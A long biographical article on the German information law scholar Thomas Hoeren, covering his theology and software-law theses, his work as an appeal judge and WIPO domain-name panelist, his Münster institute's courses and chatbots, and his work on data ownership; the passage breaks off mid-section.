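# Thomas Hoeren: the career of a German information law scholar and judge

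## How did Hoeren get from theology to computer law?

Thomas Hoeren (born 1961 in Dinslaken) is a German professor of private law who specialises in information law, which covers software, data, online services and digital content. He directs the civil law division of the Institute for Information, Telecommunications and Media Law (ITM) at the University of Münster, and from 1996 to 2011 he was also an appeal judge in Düsseldorf. According to the CV published by ITM, he also co-edits three law journals, decides disputes over internet domain names for the World Intellectual Property Organization, and has been an adjunct professor at the Fraunhofer Institute for Applied Information Technology since 2012. ITM reports that he spoke on AI and copyright at a conference in Brazil on 4 November 2026.

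His first degree, though, came from the Catholic Church.

### The steps of a German legal career

Law students in Germany finish university with a first state examination. They then complete about two years of practical training in courts, public offices and law firms and take a second state examination, which qualifies them to work as judges, public prosecutors or attorneys. Anyone who wants a professorship also needs a doctorate and, traditionally, the habilitation, a second and larger thesis. The faculty grants a licence to teach named subjects with the habilitation, but the candidate still has to wait for a "call", the offer of a chair, usually from another university.

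Hoeren studied Catholic theology and law in Münster, Tübingen and London from 1980 to 1987. In 1986 he took a licentiate in theology, a church degree above the ordinary university one, with a thesis that already dealt with computers. He passed the first state examination in law in 1987, completed his doctorate in 1989, two years before the second examination, and finished his habilitation in 1994. The usual order is to take both examinations before the doctorate, as in the short biography in Dominik Schäfers's *Korrelative Systeminterferenzen*, a habilitation thesis from the Münster faculty. Schäfers also took longer: he passed the first examination in 2008 and the second in 2012, then completed his doctorate in 2013 and his habilitation in 2019.

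### Churches and their data

Hoeren's *Kirchen und Datenschutz* ("Churches and data protection", 1986) is about the problems that automated data processing raised in canon law (the Catholic Church's internal law) and in the German law on church and state. It appeared as the first supplement to a Münster commentary on the code of canon law.

German churches have their own data protection rules because Article 140 of the Basic Law, the constitution of 1949, lets every religious community regulate and administer its own affairs within the limits of the law that applies to everyone. The article carries this provision over from 1919. The churches count their members' records among their own affairs. The large churches are also corporations under public law, and as such may tax their members. The Federal Data Protection Act of 1977, Germany's first, covered public authorities and private bodies,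 and under the prevailing interpretation it did not bind these large churches.

To collect church tax, a church needs to know where people live, which confession they belong to and how much they earn. The state holds most of this data. The 1977 act let authorities pass it to a church only if the church had adequate safeguards, so the churches had a practical motive, as well as a constitutional right, to write their own rules. Catalogue keywords for *Kirchen und Datenschutz* include autonomy, church tax and canon 223, which allows church authorities to restrict the rights of the faithful for the common good. These keywords suggest that the thesis is about who makes the rules for a church's files and what rights members can assert against the church.

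EU law has kept this arrangement. Article 91 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, lets churches keep using comprehensive rules they already had if they bring those rules into line with the regulation. Hoeren returned to the subject when the GDPR began to apply in 2018. His publication list at the University of Münster includes a comparison of the Protestant and Catholic rules from that year, and a piece on data protection and the Jehovah's Witnesses. It also includes an essay for the 90th birthday of the Münster theologian Johann Baptist Metz. The essay's title, which translates as "What I owe to Johann B. Metz: fundamental theology and civil law", suggests that Hoeren still valued his study of theology.

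### Is a program a thing?

Hoeren entered computer law proper with his doctorate. *Softwareüberlassung als Sachkauf* (1989), roughly "The supply of software as a sale of goods", is 195 pages long and concerns standard software, which a maker distributes in identical copies to many customers. Hoeren had already written an article on where copyright and contract law meet in such deals, *Software-Ueberlassung an der Schnittstelle von Urheber- und Vertragsrecht* (1988).

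Software was difficult to fit into the German Civil Code, which has been in force since 1900. The code has developed rules for sales, leases and work done to order, and its section 90 defines a "thing" as a corporeal object, which includes a chair but not a patent. A program on a diskette could be classified either way, depending on whether one looks at the diskette or at the instructions stored on it.

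Suppose a firm pays once for an accounting program, and the program calculates interest wrongly. What can the firm demand?

The software industry liked to speak of licences. On that view, the firm has acquired a right to use an intangible good rather than bought anything, and the contract is a special kind that matches none of the models in the Code. The classification matters because, when the Code has no model for a contract, the supplier's own terms largely govern it, and a court has little to measure them against.

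Hoeren argued that a customer who pays a single price for a particular copy of a program and its manual, and keeps both for good, has bought them, even if the document is headed "licence". The customer owns the copy, and the maker keeps the copyright. Hoeren's later course script, *Skriptum IT Vertragsrecht* (2014), makes much the same argument and cites the dissertation in support, along with lawyers who took the opposite view.

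In *Softwarefehler*, a 1991 article for practising lawyers, Hoeren used the accounting program's wrongly calculated interest as a clear example of a defect. The seller has to answer for such a defect whether or not the seller is to blame. Many contracts of the time stated that "software is never free of faults", a sentence Hoeren traced to computer scientists. He thought it understandable coming from them but legally irrelevant, because sellers could not exclude the warranty through standard terms. Computer scientists count every departure from the specification as a fault, while lawyers ask whether the departure spoils the use that the contract presupposed. A program that runs perfectly in the technical sense can therefore still be defective in law.

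The firm could therefore return the program and recover the price, or keep it and pay less. It could also claim damages, for instance if the program lacked a quality that the seller had expressly promised. But a business buyer has to inspect goods promptly on delivery and report defects at once, or the law treats the goods as approved. Trivial defects did not count, and courts had come to accept a program that was out of action for up to ten per cent of its yearly operating time. If the contract did not describe what the program should do, an expert had to tell the court what an "ordinary" payroll program can do, and Hoeren remarked that every expert answered this differently.

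Sales law at that time also gave the firm no right to a repair. The law on work to order did, and it let the supplier try to fix the program before the customer could back out. Another lawyer, Mehrings, therefore proposed treating the contract as a sale but taking the remedies from the law on work to order. Some courts leaned the same way. Hoeren rejected this, writing that a contract that is a sale brings the remedies of a sale with it, however much those might need reform. The parties could agree on a right to repair, or parliament could create one. Parliament did so in 2002, and since then a buyer has had to ask for repair or replacement first.

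Ownership of the copy also mattered for resale. A rightholder who has sold a copy in the European Economic Area can no longer use copyright to stop its resale, a rule lawyers call exhaustion. If the firm had only a licence, it would have nothing to resell. Downloaded programs were the hard case because no disc changes hands. Courts in Munich refused to apply exhaustion to them, while courts in Hamburg treated downloads like DVDs. In the *Skriptum IT Vertragsrecht*, Hoeren agreed with the Hamburg courts, provided that resale does not increase the number of copies in use. The Court of Justice of the European Union took the same position in its *UsedSoft* judgment of 2012.

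Still, the objection that software is intangible is a serious one. Nobody buys an accounting program for the disk it comes on, and a downloaded program doesn't come on a disk at all. As late as 1994, the lawyer Müller-Hengstenberg published an article titled "Computer software is not a thing".

The Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, dealt with the question in stages. On 4 November 1987, before Hoeren had his doctorate, it decided a case about a dealer who had acquired a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code. According to Hoeren and Pinelli's *IT-Vertragsrecht* (2024), the court treated the permanent supply of software for a single payment as a sale of goods, or at least as a contract resembling one. This left the theoretical question open but settled most of the practical one. In 2006 the court went further and expressly called software a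 thing within the meaning of section 90. It reasoned that a program must be stored on a physical medium before anyone can use it, and compared it to a book, which is undoubtedly a thing even though people buy it for its content. The case concerned software that customers used over a network for a limited time, and the court applied the law of lease.

The resistance to Hoeren's thesis came from the appeal courts, not the highest court. For years the appeal courts read the 1987 judgment narrowly and preferred to apply the law on work to order. In October 1991 the appeal court in Cologne held that even standard software fell under that law if the supplier also had to adapt the program and train the staff. Software written for one customer still counts as work to order, and so does a substantial adaptation of a standard program. Hoeren's thesis holds for ready-made programs that customers buy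 once and keep, a smaller share of the market now that so many suppliers sell subscriptions.

The Civil Code extends the rules on sale to rights and "other objects", so lawyers can now apply them to a download without deciding whether it is a thing. Hoeren and Pinelli place a download between two businesses under that provision, which gives the firm with the faulty accounting program a buyer's remedies whether it received a disc or a link. For consumers, parliament added separate rules on digital products in 2021 to carry out a 2019 EU directive. These rules apply even to a disc if it serves only to carry the content. They require the supplier to provide updates, can cover consumers who provide personal data instead of money, and for one year generally require the supplier to prove that the product was sound. Hoeren and Pinelli insist that the contract is still fundamentally a sale. That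 may be right as doctrine, but section 90 has lost most of its importance for a consumer with a faulty program.

The warranty binds only the seller. Hoeren also wrote early on about the separate question of the maker's liability for damage, in *Produkthaftung für Software* (1989).

### Self-regulation and the first chair

For his habilitation, Hoeren left computers aside and wrote *Selbstregulierung im Banken- und Versicherungsrecht* (1995), "Self-regulation in banking and insurance law". Its catalogue keywords are trade associations and codes of conduct in Germany and Great Britain, so its subject was the rules that an industry writes for itself and how two legal systems deal with them.

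Germany had no statute against insider dealing, the use of confidential information to trade in shares, until the summer of 1994. Before that, banks and stock exchanges relied on voluntary guidelines. In *Selbstregulierung und Insiderrecht*, Hoeren (1993) showed that the history of such rules went back further than scholars had assumed, since German bankers had discussed one as early as 1908. When the article appeared, Hoeren was a research assistant in Münster, and it lists his doctorate in law and his licentiate in theology.

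More than thirty years later, introducing a 2026 video conversation in ITM's *Interview with Gunther Teubner*, Hoeren called the legal sociologist "an idol of my academic youth" who had significantly influenced his habilitation thesis, and credited him with suggestions for many later essays. He did not say which ideas he had taken over, but Teubner's work on private associations is a likely candidate. In his own habilitation thesis of 1978, Teubner had argued that when such associations take on public functions, their internal legal structure has to change, and that private law should push them towards more internal democracy. A banking association that writes conduct rules in place of the legislature is a good example of an association taking on a public function. A church that writes its own data protection law is also an example in its way, and on this point the habilitation seems closer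 to Hoeren's theological thesis than to his thesis on software.

The faculty granted him the habilitation on 28 June 1994 and licensed him to teach civil law, business law, civil procedure and legal informatics, the study of computing in law. Of the 67 entries in the University of Münster's *Habilitationen seit 1969* (2020), only his lists legal informatics. His first chair, which he held from 1995 at Heinrich Heine University in Düsseldorf, was in civil law and international commercial law, and he turned down a professorship at Kiel. In April 1997 he returned to Münster, where the new ITM dealt only with information law.

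## What did he do as a judge and domain-name arbitrator?

In 1996, a year after taking up his first chair, Hoeren also became a judge at the Higher Regional Court (Oberlandesgericht) of Düsseldorf. He stayed on after moving to Münster, which lies in the district of a different appeal court, at Hamm. ITM and the University of Münster's staff record, *Prof. Dr. Thomas Hoeren*, both give 2011 as the end of his judgeship. Convoco's biography, *Prof. Dr Thomas Hoeren*, gives 2012 and adds that he was a part-time judge. ITM's date is the very end of 2011, so the two dates may be no more than a day apart.

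### The 20th Civil Senate

Higher Regional Courts rank between the regional courts, which try the larger civil cases, and the Federal Court of Justice, which reviews questions of law. Their judges work in specialized panels called senates. Hoeren sat on the 20th Civil Senate in Düsseldorf, which handled copyright and competition law, among other things. "Competition law" here probably means unfair competition, such as misleading advertising, because the Düsseldorf court has separate senates for cartels.

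A 2022 judgment by the Oberlandesgericht Düsseldorf, issued after his time there, is typical of the work. A consumer association had won at least part of its case before the regional court in Kleve, and the defendant appealed. Three judges of the 20th Civil Senate heard the parties, changed part of the Kleve judgment and rejected the rest of the appeal.

German judges may not hold office in the legislature or the administration, but the German Judiciary Act lets them do research and teach at a university. The same act qualifies every full professor of law at a German university to be a judge, even without the second state examination, though Hoeren had passed it. A professor who sits part-time takes a fraction of the normal caseload and has the same vote as the other judges. Oberlandesgericht Düsseldorf's *GVP Richter 2013* (2013), a plan of the court's senates from shortly after Hoeren's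 time there, lists another professor, Haedicke, in the 2nd Civil Senate, which hears patent cases.

It isn't possible to say how Hoeren voted in any particular case. His biographies name no ruling, and no reported internet or copyright judgment can be tied to him with confidence. His membership of the senate doesn't show that he heard a given case, because a senate usually has more judges than it needs for one case. The 2nd Civil Senate had six judges in 2013, and three decide an appeal.

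The senate's well-known judgments from his years reveal little about his own views, even if his name is on them. The judges must keep their deliberations secret, even after they leave office. They decide by majority, and an outvoted judge still signs the judgment. Civil court judges, unlike those at the Federal Constitutional Court, can't publish dissents. One judge prepares the case and usually drafts the judgment, but the published text doesn't identify that judge. Since 2002 a senate has been able to let one member decide an appeal alone, but only if the case is neither especially difficult nor of fundamental importance.

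### How the domain-name procedure works

Hoeren's work on domain names is easier to trace because panelists sign their decisions. He has been a panelist for the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, since June 2000.

In the 1990s people registered the names of well-known companies as internet addresses, often to sell them to those companies. A trade mark owner had to sue, perhaps in a foreign country. In 1999 ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the domain name system, adopted a quicker procedure, the Uniform Domain Name Dispute Resolution Policy (UDRP). Anyone who registers a .com address accepts the policy as part of the contract. A panel of one or three outsiders decides each case, normally from written submissions. It can transfer or cancel the name but can't award damages, and either side may still go to court. Náhlovská reports in *Domain name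 ADR* that cases at the Czech Arbitration Court, one of the bodies that run the procedure, took 44 days on average in 2020.

The trade mark owner has to prove three things:

- The domain name is identical or confusingly similar to a mark in which the owner has rights.
- The registrant has no right or legitimate interest in the name.
- The registrant registered the name in bad faith and is using it in bad faith.

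Earlier decisions do not strictly bind a panel, but WIPO says its panels try to be consistent so that parties can predict the result.

### Umbrellas and small children

On 12 March 2001 WIPO appointed Hoeren as the sole panelist in a dispute over knirps.com. WIPO considers language and nationality, among other things, when it picks a panelist, and both mattered here because the parties were German and the case depended partly on a German word. Knirps is a famous brand of small umbrella, registered as a trade mark since 1929, but the word also means a small child.

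Kay Tomforde of Hamburg had registered the domain name in July 1999. The umbrella maker Knirps complained that he wanted several hundred thousand Deutsche Mark for it. Tomforde did not respond, so in the WIPO case *Knirps GmbH v. Kay Tomforde* (2001) Hoeren accepted the company's statements of fact as true, but he still found that the complaint could not succeed.

Hoeren first called the domain name and the mark, which differ only by ".com", confusingly similar. He then came to doubt this. He did not accept that Germans now use the word mainly for umbrellas, and he thought that no average customer would connect an insurance policy for children with an umbrella maker.

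This is the weakest part of the decision. WIPO panels now generally compare the mark with the domain name itself and consider the registrant's line of business only under the other two tests. Hoeren also cited a provision of German trade mark law that can protect a well-known mark even against use for unrelated goods, but he did not discuss whether it applied to Knirps, which he had just called famous. The result did not depend on this, since he went on to consider the other tests in case his doubts were wrong.

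Tomforde had told the company that he planned a website for "Knirps & Co.", a children's insurance policy from Hanse-Merkur. Hoeren concluded that he could not test this claim by investigating Tomforde's relationship with the insurer himself, because under the UDRP rules a panel decides on the statements and documents that the parties submit. But he thought he could look at the open internet, much as a German civil court may rely on obvious facts without proof.

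Hoeren visited knirps.com on 20 March 2001 and found a marketplace for the policy, with Tomforde listed as the contact. He checked that the telephone number worked. The insurer's site showed that it sold through independent agents, and he found a report on a 1999 baby fair that named both Tomforde and Hanse-Merkur. Several links on knirps.com were dead, and Hoeren called the homepage "rather gapful and boring", but said its design was not for him to judge.

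The company had a good reply to this. Under the policy, a registrant can show a legitimate interest by using the name for a genuine business, or preparing to, before hearing of the dispute. The company said that Tomforde had left the site on hold until February 2000 and put up simple graphics only after offering to sell the name. What Hoeren saw in March 2001 is therefore weak evidence of Tomforde's plans in 1999. The baby fair is better evidence, because it connects him with the insurer in the year he registered the name. Hoeren wrote only that Tomforde "might have had" a legitimate interest.

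Bad faith depended on whether Tomforde had registered the name primarily to sell it to the umbrella company at a profit. Hoeren used the company's own evidence against it. One of its employees had written that he telephoned Tomforde over several weeks to ask about his plans, and that Tomforde spoke of working for the insurer. Hoeren thought the high price Tomforde named during these calls did not show why he had registered the address.

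That is persuasive on the price. But in his summary of the facts, Hoeren also describes a man from an advertising agency who offered to get the name for the company in return for a cheque made out to himself, and he treats this man as Tomforde's accomplice. This makes Tomforde look much less innocent, though it is still evidence about 2000 rather than about the day he registered the name.

### A named dissent

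Nearly twenty-five years later, Hoeren sat on a three-member panel in a dispute over gabler.com, this time at the Czech Arbitration Court. Gabler Maschinenbau, a German marine technology company founded in 1962, wanted the domain from Stanley Pace, a domain-name investor who had bought it at auction in 2016. According to Raheja's *Minority Panelist Would Have Found RDNH*, the company relied at first on a pending EU trade mark application and later on an international registration from July 2025. The panel did its own research, as Hoeren had in the Knirps case, and found an EU mark that the company had applied for in 2020.

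That was still four years too late. The panel saw no evidence that the company had trade mark rights in 2016 or that Pace had been targeting it. Gabler is a common German surname, and an investor may trade in such names if he isn't trying to profit from somebody else's mark. If his interest is legitimate, he may also ask any price. The panel denied the complaint.

The panelists disagreed on whether to go further and declare the case "reverse domain name hijacking", a company's use of the procedure in bad faith to take a name from its rightful holder. Igor Motsnyi would have done so and gave nine reasons. One was that the company had turned to the procedure after failing to buy the name. Another was that it had assumed the owner was a dead man named Gabler and continued to do so after the registrar had told it otherwise. Domain Name Wire's *Marine company tries grave robbing a domain through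 UDRP* (2025) also reports this mistake.

Hoeren and the third panelist, Sozos-Christos Theodoulou, did not join him. Zak Muscovitch, commenting in the digest that carries Raheja's summary, found Motsnyi's reasons compelling and argued that panels should expressly consider such a finding whenever the facts call for it. Muscovitch is general counsel of an association of domain investors and has written a guide to the UDRP with Motsnyi, so he is not neutral. He has a point, though, because the company needed to prove bad faith at registration and had admitted that it had no information about it.

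In both cases, Hoeren decided for the registrant and treated a high asking price as weak evidence of bad faith. Two cases are too few to show a general leaning.

### Disputes over .eu

ITM's CV also describes Hoeren as an arbitrator for the European Commission in the allocation of .eu domains. It dates both this work and his WIPO role "since June 2000", but that date can only fit the WIPO role, because the Czech Arbitration Court started handling .eu disputes in 2006.

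The rules for .eu are more generous to complainants than the UDRP. A complainant needs to show either that the registrant has no right or legitimate interest in the name, or that the registrant registered or used it in bad faith. In its answers to an ICANN questionnaire, the Czech Arbitration Court gave the example of a licensee who acquires a name honestly, loses the licence and then uses the name in bad faith. Under the UDRP, the trade mark owner may have no remedy because the registration was honest. The court nevertheless reported that complainants' success rate was basically the same under both sets of rules.

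The best evidence of Hoeren's part in this field is an overview of panel views that the Czech Arbitration Court published in August 2012. The court prepared this first edition with Hoeren, Matthias Försterling and Tereza Bartošková of ITM and a group of helpers. The law firm Bird & Bird worked on the second edition, *Overview of CAC Panel Views on Selected Questions* (2016).

The overview sorts the answers to recurring questions into consensus, majority and minority views. The questions include whether a family name can support a claim, whether an offer to sell is a sign of bad faith, and whether panels may investigate for themselves. Such a guide is useful because no panel has to follow another's decisions. The second edition reports that panels treat earlier decisions as persuasive and tend to give fuller reasons when they depart from them. It also reports that national law counts when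 a panel decides whether someone has a right to a name, and gives the German protection of family names as an example.

Hoeren has also written about domain-name law, for instance in the handbook chapter *Rechtsprobleme beim Erwerb von Domains* ("Legal problems in acquiring domain names").

### Advising the Commission and DENIC

The Legal Advisory Board was a group of outside lawyers who advised the European Commission on the law of the information market. It reported to Directorate-General XIII, the department then responsible for telecommunications and information technology. According to ITM's CV, Hoeren advised the Commission there until 2004. The International League of Competition Law's online profile, *Hoeren Thomas Johann*, still describes this work in the present tense, although it mentions a prize he won in 2005. ITM's date seems more reliable because the profile wrongly lists his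 licentiate in theology as a doctorate.

He was also a member of the Commission's task force on intellectual property. His biographies do not describe what the task force or the Legal Advisory Board worked on, or what he contributed to either, and they do not link him to any particular directive.

He also joined the scientific advisory board of DENIC, the cooperative that runs the registry for .de addresses. DENIC gives a name to the first person who applies and does not check whether someone else has a better right to it. The UDRP doesn't cover .de, so a company that wants such a name back normally has to sue the holder in a German court. DENIC can mark the name as disputed, which stops the holder from passing it on in the meantime. In 2001 the Federal Court of Justice confirmed that DENIC has to cancel a name itself only if the infringement is obvious.

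## What has he built and published at Münster?

While he was a judge in Düsseldorf and decided domain-name disputes, Hoeren was building up ITM, which dates from 1997 and has two divisions. His own division, civil law, covers contracts, copyright and liability. Bernd Holznagel headed the public law division, which covers broadcasting and telecommunications regulation. Both were still teaching ITM's joint course in 2021/22.

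### The institute and its money

ITM's *Tätigkeitsbericht 2001/02* (activity report) names *Informationsgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the distribution of information, as the institute's guiding idea. Knowledge had become a scarce good that people could sell, so the law had to settle who owns it and who may have access to it. Copyright and patents give their holders exclusive control, while other rules provide access, such as a citizen's right to see official files or a broadcaster's right to report briefly on public events. The institute was already worried that whoever controls the search engines can decide what reaches the consumer. The idea is more a research programme than a theory, because it offers no test for when access should take priority over ownership.

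Much of the work depended on outside money. The state of North Rhine-Westphalia recognised ITM as a competence centre, and the EU paid for projects such as a helpdesk on intellectual property. Another project involved legal advice to DFN, the association that runs the German universities' research network. In 2002 nine people in Hoeren's division worked on the helpdesk, the DFN project and another EU project, RESPECT. The advisory board included a former federal minister of justice, a lobbyist for AOL Time Warner and a patent attorney from the appliance maker Miele.

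Later funders include the federal research ministry and the Volkswagen Foundation, which paid for a refugee scholar from Ukraine. The University of Münster's research database page *Institute for Information, Telecommunication and Media Law (ITM)* lists 53 projects and 997 publications for the whole institute. The German Research Foundation (DFG) funded a project by Hoeren on how the academic study of information law came about.

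Hoeren served as dean of the law faculty from 2012, just after he left the bench, until 2014. He still heads the civil law division. He spent the winter of 2025/26 on research leave at the European University Institute near Florence, where ITM lists him as a visiting fellow until January 2026. In October 2026 he opened a new round of ITM's online course, and that autumn his division was advertising a half-time research post.

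### The research centre for intellectual property

In 1998 Hoeren also became director of a research centre attached to ITM. ITM's *Concept* explains that universities were neglecting patents and trade marks despite their practical importance, and that new disputes over software patents and domain names had brought this old field close to information law.

The university could contribute little money, so the centre relied on project grants and a supporting association. The association's members were mostly companies, including Miele, the farm machinery maker Claas and the chemicals group BASF, along with patent attorneys. Such companies have an interest in strong patents, which is a reason for some caution about the centre's research. One of its training projects dealt with inventions made at universities. Until February 2002 a German professor's invention belonged to the professor, and the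 university could claim a share of the proceeds only in exceptional cases. Since then professors have had to report their inventions, and the university can claim and exploit them, much as other employers can. Universities therefore needed staff who understood patents, and ITM helped to develop an online course of 30 to 40 hours for them.

The centre also trained students in patent and trade mark law, with practising lawyers as teachers. Founded in 1998, it celebrated its 25th anniversary in February 2025. The main speaker, according to ITM's *Anniversary celebration 25 years of the Intellectual Property Research Center*, was Thomas Kühnen, who had written his doctorate at ITM and become a presiding judge at the Higher Regional Court of Düsseldorf.

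The association still awarded a dissertation prize in February 2026. In September, Hoeren announced on the institute's blog, *Author Archives*, that the association would dissolve effective 31 December 2026 and that the centre would close at the same time, though ITM itself continues.

### How many doctorates?

According to ITM's website, the institute has produced more than 150 doctorates since 1997. Hoeren, writing about a seminar on old ITM theses, mentions a pool of more than 200 dissertations. The two figures are compatible, but neither comes with a definition of what was counted.

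The university's database lists 146 doctorates under the institute's name, but Hoeren did not supervise all of them. Fabian Wittreck, for example, supervised one on predictive policing. The list is probably missing many recent theses, since the entries at the top date from 2023, 2018 and 2016. It may also leave out candidates at other universities, such as the Hamburg lawyer Lars Rieck, who defended a thesis on tattoos and copyright at Chemnitz with Hoeren as an examiner.

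The early pace makes 200 believable. In 2001/02, more than 30 people were writing doctorates in the civil law division alone, and five to ten finished each semester. Even at ten a year, the division would have passed 200 in the early 2020s. "More than 150" is most likely an outdated figure, though the larger count may also include theses from both divisions or from other universities.

Continuous supervision of so many candidates was difficult, according to the 2001/02 report, and they met as a group only once a year. A smaller group of ten external candidates met Hoeren in Emden in September 2025. Their topics included electronic patient files and copyright in DIN standards, the German technical norms.

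The seminar on old theses, "Best of ITM", is a good idea for a field that dates quickly. Ten students each reviewed a dissertation and checked whether it still held up. ITM also encouraged them to interview the author and put the recording on Hoeren's YouTube channel.

### Journals and case notes

German courts cite legal scholars much more freely than courts in many other countries. A judge who is unsure about a point of law usually starts with a commentary, a book that goes through a statute section by section and collects the rulings and opinions on each. If the point is new, the commentaries may have little on it, and the judge turns to the journals. Journals also print judgments, often with a note by a professor or practitioner on whether the court got it right, and later courts may cite that note.

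Journals carry particular weight in a young field. In its 2001/02 report, ITM described information law as a subject that scholars had hardly systematised yet and that courts and authorities had largely shaped through their decisions.

Hoeren was at *Computer und Recht*, a journal of computer law, until 1997. In 1998 he became a co-editor of *MultiMedia und Recht* (MMR), a new journal of information and media law. He also co-edits *Rechtstheorie*, on legal theory, and the *International Journal of Law and Information Technology*, published in Oxford. His CV at ITM lists all three posts as current. The title of co-editor is little indication of how much of the selecting and editing he does himself, since German law journals usually have an editorial office for the daily work.

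One of Hoeren's case notes discusses a 2024 judgment about photo wallpaper. The wallpaper's owners, including a hotel, had put pictures of their rooms online, and the company that held the rights to the wallpaper photograph sued. The Federal Court of Justice rejected the claims. It held that anyone who sells photo wallpaper without stating any restrictions must expect buyers to photograph their rooms and publish the pictures, and therefore implicitly consents to this. Hoeren called the judgment one of the court's "most beautiful rulings" on copyright contracts. He pointed out the difference between granting a right by contract and merely consenting to a use, which is enough to make the use lawful even for people who have no contract with the photographer.

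### The free textbook and the handbooks

Hoeren's best-known text is probably *Internetrecht*, a German course script on internet law that is free to download. It covers domain names, copyright, advertising, online contracts, data protection and liability. In the 2010s it ran to more than 500 pages, and a new version came out about twice a year. Students benefited from the free access and practitioners from the frequent updates, since a printed textbook on these subjects can be out of date before it goes on sale. ITM has offered the script as a free ebook together with a companion on IT law.

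The large reference works are commercial. Hoeren edited the *Handbuch Multimedia-Recht* with Holznagel and the criminal lawyer Ulrich Sieber. It is a loose-leaf handbook whose subscribers receive replacement pages as the law changes. Many authors contributed a chapter each, so the handbook reflects Hoeren's role as an organiser of the field more than his own views. *IT-Vertragsrecht*, a book on IT contracts, is closer to his own research and argues for treating ready-made software as goods. His co-author, Stefan Pinelli, heads the digital law department at Volkswagen and has lectured in the institute's online course, as Hoeren reports.

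One book, *Zivilrechtliche Entdecker* ("Civil law explorers", 2001), has nothing to do with computers and portrays jurists who discovered new concepts in private law. C.H. Beck has licensed a Chinese translation to Peking University Press. Hoeren dates the work to his time in Düsseldorf, which ended in 1997, so the book must have taken some years to appear.

### From an art law clinic to a worldwide course

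The menu on ITM's *Seminar* page lists an Art Law Clinic under research. In a law clinic, students work on real legal problems under supervision, usually for people who could not otherwise pay for advice. Hoeren has been interested in art law since at least August 2001, when he taught a seminar on the law of the art trade at the Ashmolean Museum in Oxford. In 2025 he reported on a video discussion among art law clinics from Germany, Georgia, South Africa and Austria about their history and problems.

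The institute's extra training in information law grew into a much larger project, Law of the Digital Economy (LDE). The original course already existed in 2001, with two semesters, written exams, a seminar and a certificate. It later went online, and in 2021/22 it opened to students from all over Germany. LDE started in 2024 and kept much of this format, but it is in English and open to students worldwide.

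Lectures run on Zoom and YouTube. In the first round, the winter semester covered copyright, unfair competition and data protection, and ended with an open-book exam. The summer semester covered the EU's newer laws on data, platforms and AI, and participants wrote essays. According to ITM's *News at the halfway point of LDE*, more than 700 people registered. About 43 per cent came from business, including Amazon, Google and Deutsche Bank, and the rest from universities. Students from Georgia, Uzbekistan, Turkey and Austria outnumbered those from Münster.

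ITM's *New partners in LDE* lists the first partners as Tbilisi State University, Queen Mary in London, the University of Lisbon and Tashkent State University of Law. Later partners include Stellenbosch in South Africa, Istanbul Bilgi, the Federal University of Paraná in Brazil and the university in Palma de Mallorca, which had been sending guest researchers to ITM since at least 2000. The Georgian Bar Association counts the course towards its members' compulsory training.

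The first round had no special funding. Since the second round, non-students have paid €200, partly to cover the cost of marking. More than 200 people completed the second round in 2026.

The participants' comments that ITM has published are all enthusiastic, but the organisers selected them. A lawyer in Lisbon, quoted in ITM's *LDE Participant feedback* (2025), gave specific reasons for liking the course, namely its use of real cases and Hoeren's "dry and direct way of presenting". The more than 250 final essays that the institute received in August 2025, some from Angola, Taiwan and Ecuador, are better evidence of commitment. If each participant wrote one, about a third of those who had registered stayed to the end, which is a lot for a free online course.

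Hoeren and Philip Arne Mayer, a research associate at ITM, chose some of the essays for a book, also called *Law of the Digital Economy* (2026). The 153-page book opens a new series for research on digital law, as Hoeren explained in *New LDE Publication*.

### Chatbots and the 250 essays

The staff at first thought ChatGPT could help them read all these essays, but they soon gave up the idea and began reading them all themselves.

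This is striking because the institute had built a chatbot for similar work only months before. RechtsMentor, which ITM presented in March 2025, is a version of ChatGPT with the institute's own instructions, and it serves teachers and law students. It suggests topics, creates practice cases and corrects papers. Its makers first worked on the *Votum*, the written assessment that explains a paper's grade. In ITM's *New chatbot RechtsMentor*, the developer was "pleasantly surprised by the first result", but called the bot a very early version and hoped it would always follow the instructions. A function for correcting bibliographies was still to come.

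An earlier bot from the institute answers questions on German IT law and drafts contracts. Hoeren and Rombach (2025) used it as a case study of how legal practice can adopt AI without much technical effort. Merlin Rombach, a research associate, also helped with RechtsMentor. A third bot, REF-GPT, helps trainee lawyers work through prosecution files. Hoeren enlisted a trainee, Stefanie Peters, because his own experience of a prosecutor's office was more than 30 years old.

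ITM calls them all experiments, warns that they hallucinate and says they cannot replace careful human checking. It also advises users not to enter personal or confidential data unless they have to, because everything they type goes to OpenAI. A real prosecution file consists largely of such data, so a careful trainee can use REF-GPT only with practice files or anonymised ones.

The institute still wants students to learn to use these tools, because their future employers already do. In 2026 it added a free one-semester course for AI officers, who oversee an organisation's use of AI. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, does not require anyone to appoint such an officer, so the certificate is evidence of training, not a legal qualification. The course covered the act, ethics, information security, data law and liability. More than 100 people had completed it by August, according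 to ITM's *AI Officer Course Successfully Completed*. The graduates quoted there include an AI governance expert at the insurer UNIQA and a company lawyer writing a doctorate on AI literacy.

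## How did his work lead to data and AI law?

Hoeren's work on AI grew out of a question the carmaker Daimler asked him in 2012: who owns the driving data in a vehicle's data recorder? Few lawyers had thought about this. The driver, the manufacturer, a garage and an insurer may all want the data, and each can give a reason for having it.

### Who owns the data in a car?

The car's owner also owns the recorder, but that doesn't determine who may use its data. Ownership under the German Civil Code covers only physical things, not data. Copyright protects creative works, and speed readings aren't creative. Data protection law applies only to data about an identifiable person, and it lets that person object to misuse but doesn't give them a right they can sell.

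Hoeren looked for an answer in criminal law. Section 303a of the Criminal Code punishes people who unlawfully delete, suppress or alter data. To apply it, a court must know whose data they are, and criminal lawyers often assign data to the person who first recorded them, an act they call the *Skripturakt* (act of writing). In a 2013 article in MMR, Hoeren tried out the same test in civil law. The test is hard to apply to cars, because the driver produces the data by driving but the manufacturer's software records them.

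Hoeren called the idea "data ownership", and the term caught on almost immediately. About twenty dissertations and many articles followed. Most of them discussed whether parliament should create a new right, while Hoeren had wanted to know what existing law already provided. In a chapter for Tereza Pertot's *Rechte an Daten* (2020), under the heading "I am to blame!", he admitted that the label had been imprecise and probably a mistake.

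### From ownership to possession

Ownership lets one person exclude everyone else. That makes less sense for data than for a car, because any number of people can use the same data without using them up, while two people can't drive a car to different places at once. Data protection law also already covers personal data comprehensively, as the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *Arguments Against Data Ownership* points out.

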